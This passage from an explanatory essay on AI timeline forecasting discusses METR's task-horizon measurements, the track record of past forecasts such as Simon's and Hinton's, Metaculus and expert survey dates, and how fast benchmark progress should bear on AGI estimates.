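Forecasts also depend on the choice of tasks. METR mostly uses programming, machine learning and computer security tasks that have clear instructions and that a program can score. They don't test whether a model can handle objects, win a colleague's trust, remember a client for months or notice that a project isn't worth doing. In 2025, METR looked at other fields and found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. So there isn't one horizon for all work, and combining the horizons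 would require weights again. METR's tasks are close to the right ones for forecasting an automated coder, though.

### The record of the forecasters

Some famous forecasts set dates that were much too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years. Programs became good at reading many kinds of scan, but American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. Both men saw machines succeed at some tasks and drew conclusions about whole jobs.

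In December 2024, Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was 14 October 2026. That date passed with the question still open, so this forecast may also prove too early. This is only weak evidence against the forecasters, since they gave a 50% chance that it would take longer.

Forecasters have often underestimated how soon AI would do well on specific tests. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

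The 2026 survey is another example. When it opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, but METR's result for Mythos raised the record to 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The forecast of 2030 for eight-hour tasks also looks late. Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes about 2.4 doublings, which would happen by September 2027 at the rate METR found for 2019 to 2025, one doubling every seven months. Progress has been faster since then. The median expert must have expected a considerable slowdown.

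80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed the forecasts of five groups of experts. All five had shortened their estimates in recent years, but none seemed especially reliable.

The experts who forecast AGI for 2050 were too cautious about mathematics and software, but that alone doesn't show that their AGI forecast is too late. How far they should revise it depends on why AI systems' scores rise together. If one general ability lies behind the scores, unexpectedly fast progress on tests is a good reason to expect AGI much sooner. If developers have to work on each ability separately, the same progress is much weaker evidence about untested tasks, which matter because the Institute's definition requires AI to do well in every non-physical occupation.
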